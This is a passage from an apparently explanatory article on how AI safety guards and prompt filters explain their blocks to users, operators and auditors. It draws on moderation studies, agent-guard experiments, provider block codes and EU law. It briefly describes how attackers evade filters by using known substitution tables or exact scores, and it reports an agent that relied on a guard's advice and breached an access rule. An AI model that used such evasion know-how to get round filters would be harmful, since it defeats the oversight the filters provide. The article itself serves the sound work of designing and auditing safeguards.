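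AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow the rules. That is accurate for the step from formal statements to result, but the earlier step of translating text into those statements has only a confidence score between 0 and 1, described in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends one set of tests for the rules and another for the translation.

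A system can rely less on translation if it takes some facts from elsewhere. *LEANGUARD* (2026), unrelated to the similarly named encoder in Na's study, checks the actions that AI agents propose to take with software tools. It tests each action against a reviewed policy, the agent's earlier actions and trusted information about the current state. Its guarantees hold only if the formal policy and that information are right. Suppose an agent turns the column 3 request into a command to stop process 4121. The operating system records who owns that process, so no language model has to answer question C. A language model would still have to work out that "the process that is still running" meant process 4121.

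## What to tell operators, users and auditors

After a guard blocks the request about column 3, its operator may have a matched phrase, highlighted words, a rationale and perhaps a list of answers to policy questions. The user, the operator and a later auditor each need different parts of this material.

### What each reader needs

Users need to know that a filter made the decision, which rule it applied and how to appeal. The policy category is usually enough for an appeal. For example, if a question about killing a computer process is blocked under the rule on violence, the user can explain that "killing" here means stopping a program. A reviewer who reads the prompt independently will agree, regardless of what produced the classifier's score. An unfaithful reason does more harm when the user wants to reword the request, because changing the part named in the reason may not lift the block.

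People also care about what they get instead of an answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Responses that gave general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Users' actual motives had a negligible effect. A filter that only blocks can't offer such a response, because the prompt never reaches the model that would write it.

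The operator needs to find false alarms and their causes. Suppose the guard blocks a request because it contains the word "Ignore", but gives the rationale that the user wants to disrupt a running computer system. The operator adds an exception for people who stop their own programs, then tests it with "Stop the process that is still running." The request passes, but it would have passed without the exception because it doesn't contain "Ignore". The guard still blocks "Ignore the header row and add up column 4" because the operator fixed the stated cause instead of the actual one.

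If a stored rule decided the block, the matched rule is the best evidence for an operator. For a neural guard, deletion tests and word swaps on a batch of false alarms are more useful than rationales. Rationales can still help sort thousands of blocks into groups worth testing, as long as the operator doesn't mistake the groups for causes.

An auditor needs to know what would have changed the verdict, such as different wording, a higher threshold, another version of the policy or the removal of one filter. The guard's own explanation can't establish this, so the auditor needs the original prompt, the versions and settings in use at the time, and a way to rerun the case with one thing changed. Without these, an unfaithful reason can hide unequal treatment. If a guard blocks a message because of its dialect but the stated reason is a rule on harassment, an auditor who checks only whether the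 rule could apply may approve the decision.

### Do explanations save moderators time?

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, each of whom judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the general text of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and a third had tags on particular words showing, for example, who the post attacked and which words demeaned them.

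The general rule text saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. With tags, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster and 12% were slower. The slower ones had all started with the tagged posts, so they may have needed time to get used to the material.

The tags came from human annotators, so a real classifier would probably save less time. The researchers did not use a model's output because the best model then available for producing such explanations had an F1 of only 52.96%. They included some errors in the tags, and moderators' accuracy held up even on the 10% of posts that broke no rule. This suggests that experienced moderators, at least, don't accept every reason they are given.

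The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests using language models to point reviewers to problem passages and the relevant parts of a policy. The models are good at this, though they may struggle to give consistent verdicts.

### When explanations make people accept wrong verdicts

People without a moderator's training may be easier to mislead. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Non-hateful tweets averaged 3.16 with no argument, 3.64 with a short argument that they were hateful and 2.73 with a short argument that they weren't. When people saw both arguments, the average was 3.14, almost the same as with neither.

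The team reports that the explanations caused people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. This is probably an overestimate, because it counts differences from the majority verdict of three other people who saw no explanation, and two groups of three will sometimes disagree anyway.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, also compared one-sided and two-sided advice. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German law. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a rationale, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. Each person in the two AI groups saw two illegal posts, and the researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong for one of them. The table shows how often these two groups chose the right provision.

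| AI advice | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The 4.7-point loss with correct advice could be due to chance, but the 28-point gain with wrong advice is too large for that. If we take both at face value and call the share of wrong advice e, the two designs do equally well when

86.7(1 − e) + 46.0e = 82.0(1 − e) + 74.0e,

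which gives e ≈ 0.14. Arguments for and against should therefore produce more correct decisions overall if the advice is wrong more than about 14% of the time. People who review blocked prompts could easily face a higher rate. When one version of ARBITER screened an unfamiliar test set, about 44% of the prompts it flagged were safe.

When the advice was correct, the median decision took 236 seconds with the two-sided design, compared with 204 with the single suggestion. The two-sided design also didn't improve the reasons that people wrote in their own reports. Plausible mistakes did the most damage in this experiment, because people rejected an irrelevant provision more readily than one close to the right answer. A guard's rationale that names the wrong rule from the right area of policy might mislead reviewers in the same way.

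Another option is to show reviewers the evidence and let them draw the conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked the factual accuracy of AI outputs. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it displayed its label, confidence and explanation, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. A reviewer of blocked prompts could first see the prompt and the relevant policy clause, then see the guard's verdict only after making a provisional decision.

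More persuasive explanations are unlikely to help people make more accurate decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation changed how much people relied on the AI but not how often their decisions were right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) describes earlier studies in which explanations, including human-written ones, seemed to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

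None of the three moderation experiments used reasons from a working classifier. They show how convincing text affects readers, but not whether faithful reasons lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones. There is some reason to expect faithful reasons to help with false alarms. A reviewer who reads that the score rose because a request opens with "Ignore" will probably overturn the block at once, while one who reads a fluent paragraph about computer abuse is more likely to uphold it.

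### Guards that advise AI agents

Some guards send their reasons to another AI model. Huang and colleagues trained one that adds its explanation to a risky prompt and sends both to the main model, which then decides how to answer. They report that the main model responds better than it does with the prompt alone. But a warning might make a model more careful even if the explanation were useless.

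In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with AI agents that do digital office tasks. Before each action that needs checking, a guard predicts the consequences and decides whether to allow it. If the guard blocks the action, the agent receives feedback and proposes another. In one condition, the researchers kept the guard's risk judgement but replaced its explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains folders and documents. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B, which served as both agent and guard.

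| Condition | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal feedback | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Guard's risk judgement reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |

Compared with normal feedback, the irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49 points. The agent was therefore safer with a guard even when the explanation contained nothing useful. The bottom row shows that a safety score can be misleading on its own. Reversing the guard's judgement blocked actions that the guard considered safe, and the agent completed very little, which left it fewer chances to do harm, such as sending a report that contains private data.

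GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern as Qwen when given irrelevant text, but both scores fell for Gemini-3.7-Flash. So we can't conclude that irrelevant explanations generally make agents safer. The Qwen result does show that a benefit from feedback is not evidence that its content was informative.

The lower task completion suggests that the normal feedback contained something useful, probably about how to revise a blocked action. It doesn't show that the explanation was the useful part, because the irrelevant condition also removed the risk score, the policy information and the suggested actions.

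Agents can also rely too much on a guard. In one case in the study, an agent asked for advice before filing a compliance report. The guard predicted no violation, and the agent treated this as support for filing. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

### What AI providers return

When a guard blocks a prompt, the user usually sees less than the operator does. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's screening services send the match fields to the developer's program, and the developer decides what to display. Amazon Bedrock lets its customers write the message that replaces a blocked prompt, so the message may be unrelated to the particular case.

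According to their 2025 documentation, the major model interfaces returned similarly brief explanations. Google's Gemini interface returned a block reason, such as `SAFETY` or `BLOCKLIST`. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returned an error with the code `content_filter` and a severity level for each category of harm. When Anthropic's classifiers stopped a response, its interface returned the stop reason `refusal` and left the developer to write any message to the user.

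These codes help a program handle a block, and a category gives the user some idea of the rule. Neither the codes nor the category shows what in the prompt raised the score, so a developer who wants to give users a more specific reason has to find or generate it separately. The developer may then be tempted to display a rationale that nobody has tested.

### What European law requires

Three EU laws give people a right to reasons or information about some automated decisions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground and the ways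 to object.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Providing a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough.

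Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can obtain clear and meaningful explanations from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, about certain decisions made with the high-risk systems listed in Annex III (European Commission, *Article 86*). The annex covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The Act's introductory text refers to decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output (DATUREX, *Recital 171*). This is looser than the GDPR's "solely", so the right may apply even if a person signs off on the decision. AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

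Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but does not postpone Article 86, so the right in Article 86 formally applies already. However, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can use Article 86 before those rules take effect.

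The table shows how these laws would probably apply to a prompt filter.

| Law | Probably outside | Possibly or clearly inside |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | A private chatbot prompt blocked before the model answers | A post that a social network removes after a guard flags it |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | One refused spreadsheet request | An automatic account ban that costs someone their livelihood |
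| AI Act, Article 86 | A general-purpose prompt filter | A filter whose output largely decides a job application |

The user with the column 3 request therefore probably has no right to a reason under any of these laws. Where the laws do apply, a plausible justification may not be enough. The DSA requires the facts relied on, and the court's ruling concerns the principles actually applied. An invented reason would be hard to reconcile with either, though neither requires a map of attention heads.

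### Reasons that help attackers

A detailed reason can also help the people a filter is meant to stop. In Munirathinam's small trial, an attacker who knew a detector's substitution table avoided every match. Exact scores can help just as much, because an attacker can use them to check whether each new version is closer to passing.

Faithful reasons pose a greater risk to the filter than made-up ones. If the guard truthfully reports that "Ignore" caused the block, an honest user can reword a spreadsheet request, but an attacker also learns which word to avoid. A made-up reason about computer abuse reveals less but misleads the honest user. A safer way to protect the filter is to give a true but less detailed reason, such as the policy category, along with a route to human review. Fixing the guard's reaction to "Ignore" would also remove most of the conflict between informing users and protecting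 the filter.

How much to reveal depends on the harm that could result if someone evades the filter. A shop can tell a customer which swear word its review form rejected, because getting round that filter does little harm. The public should be told much less about what triggers a filter against weapons instructions, though operators and auditors can still receive the full record under access controls. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* takes a similar approach to trade secrets. A company that claims them must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see.

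### A sample evidence record

An operator could keep a record like the one below for the column 3 request. The values are invented. The system blocks any prompt with an unsafe score of at least 0.5, and its phrase list is set to detect only.

| Evidence | What it is | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe score 0.62, threshold 0.5, guard version 3.1 | Deciding rule | Operator and auditor |
| "kill the", found in the phrase list; no action taken | Accompanying match | Operator and auditor |
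| Changing "Ignore" to "Skip" lowers the score to 0.10; a control edit, "noise" to "static", leaves it at 0.61 | Tested influence | Operator and auditor |
| "The user wants to disrupt a running computer system." | Untested rationale | Operator and auditor, with this label |

The user would see a shorter message: "An automatic filter blocked this request under our computer abuse policy. You can ask a person to review it." An operator with the full record would start by testing other harmless requests that begin with "Ignore", and would not change the policy on stopping programs.
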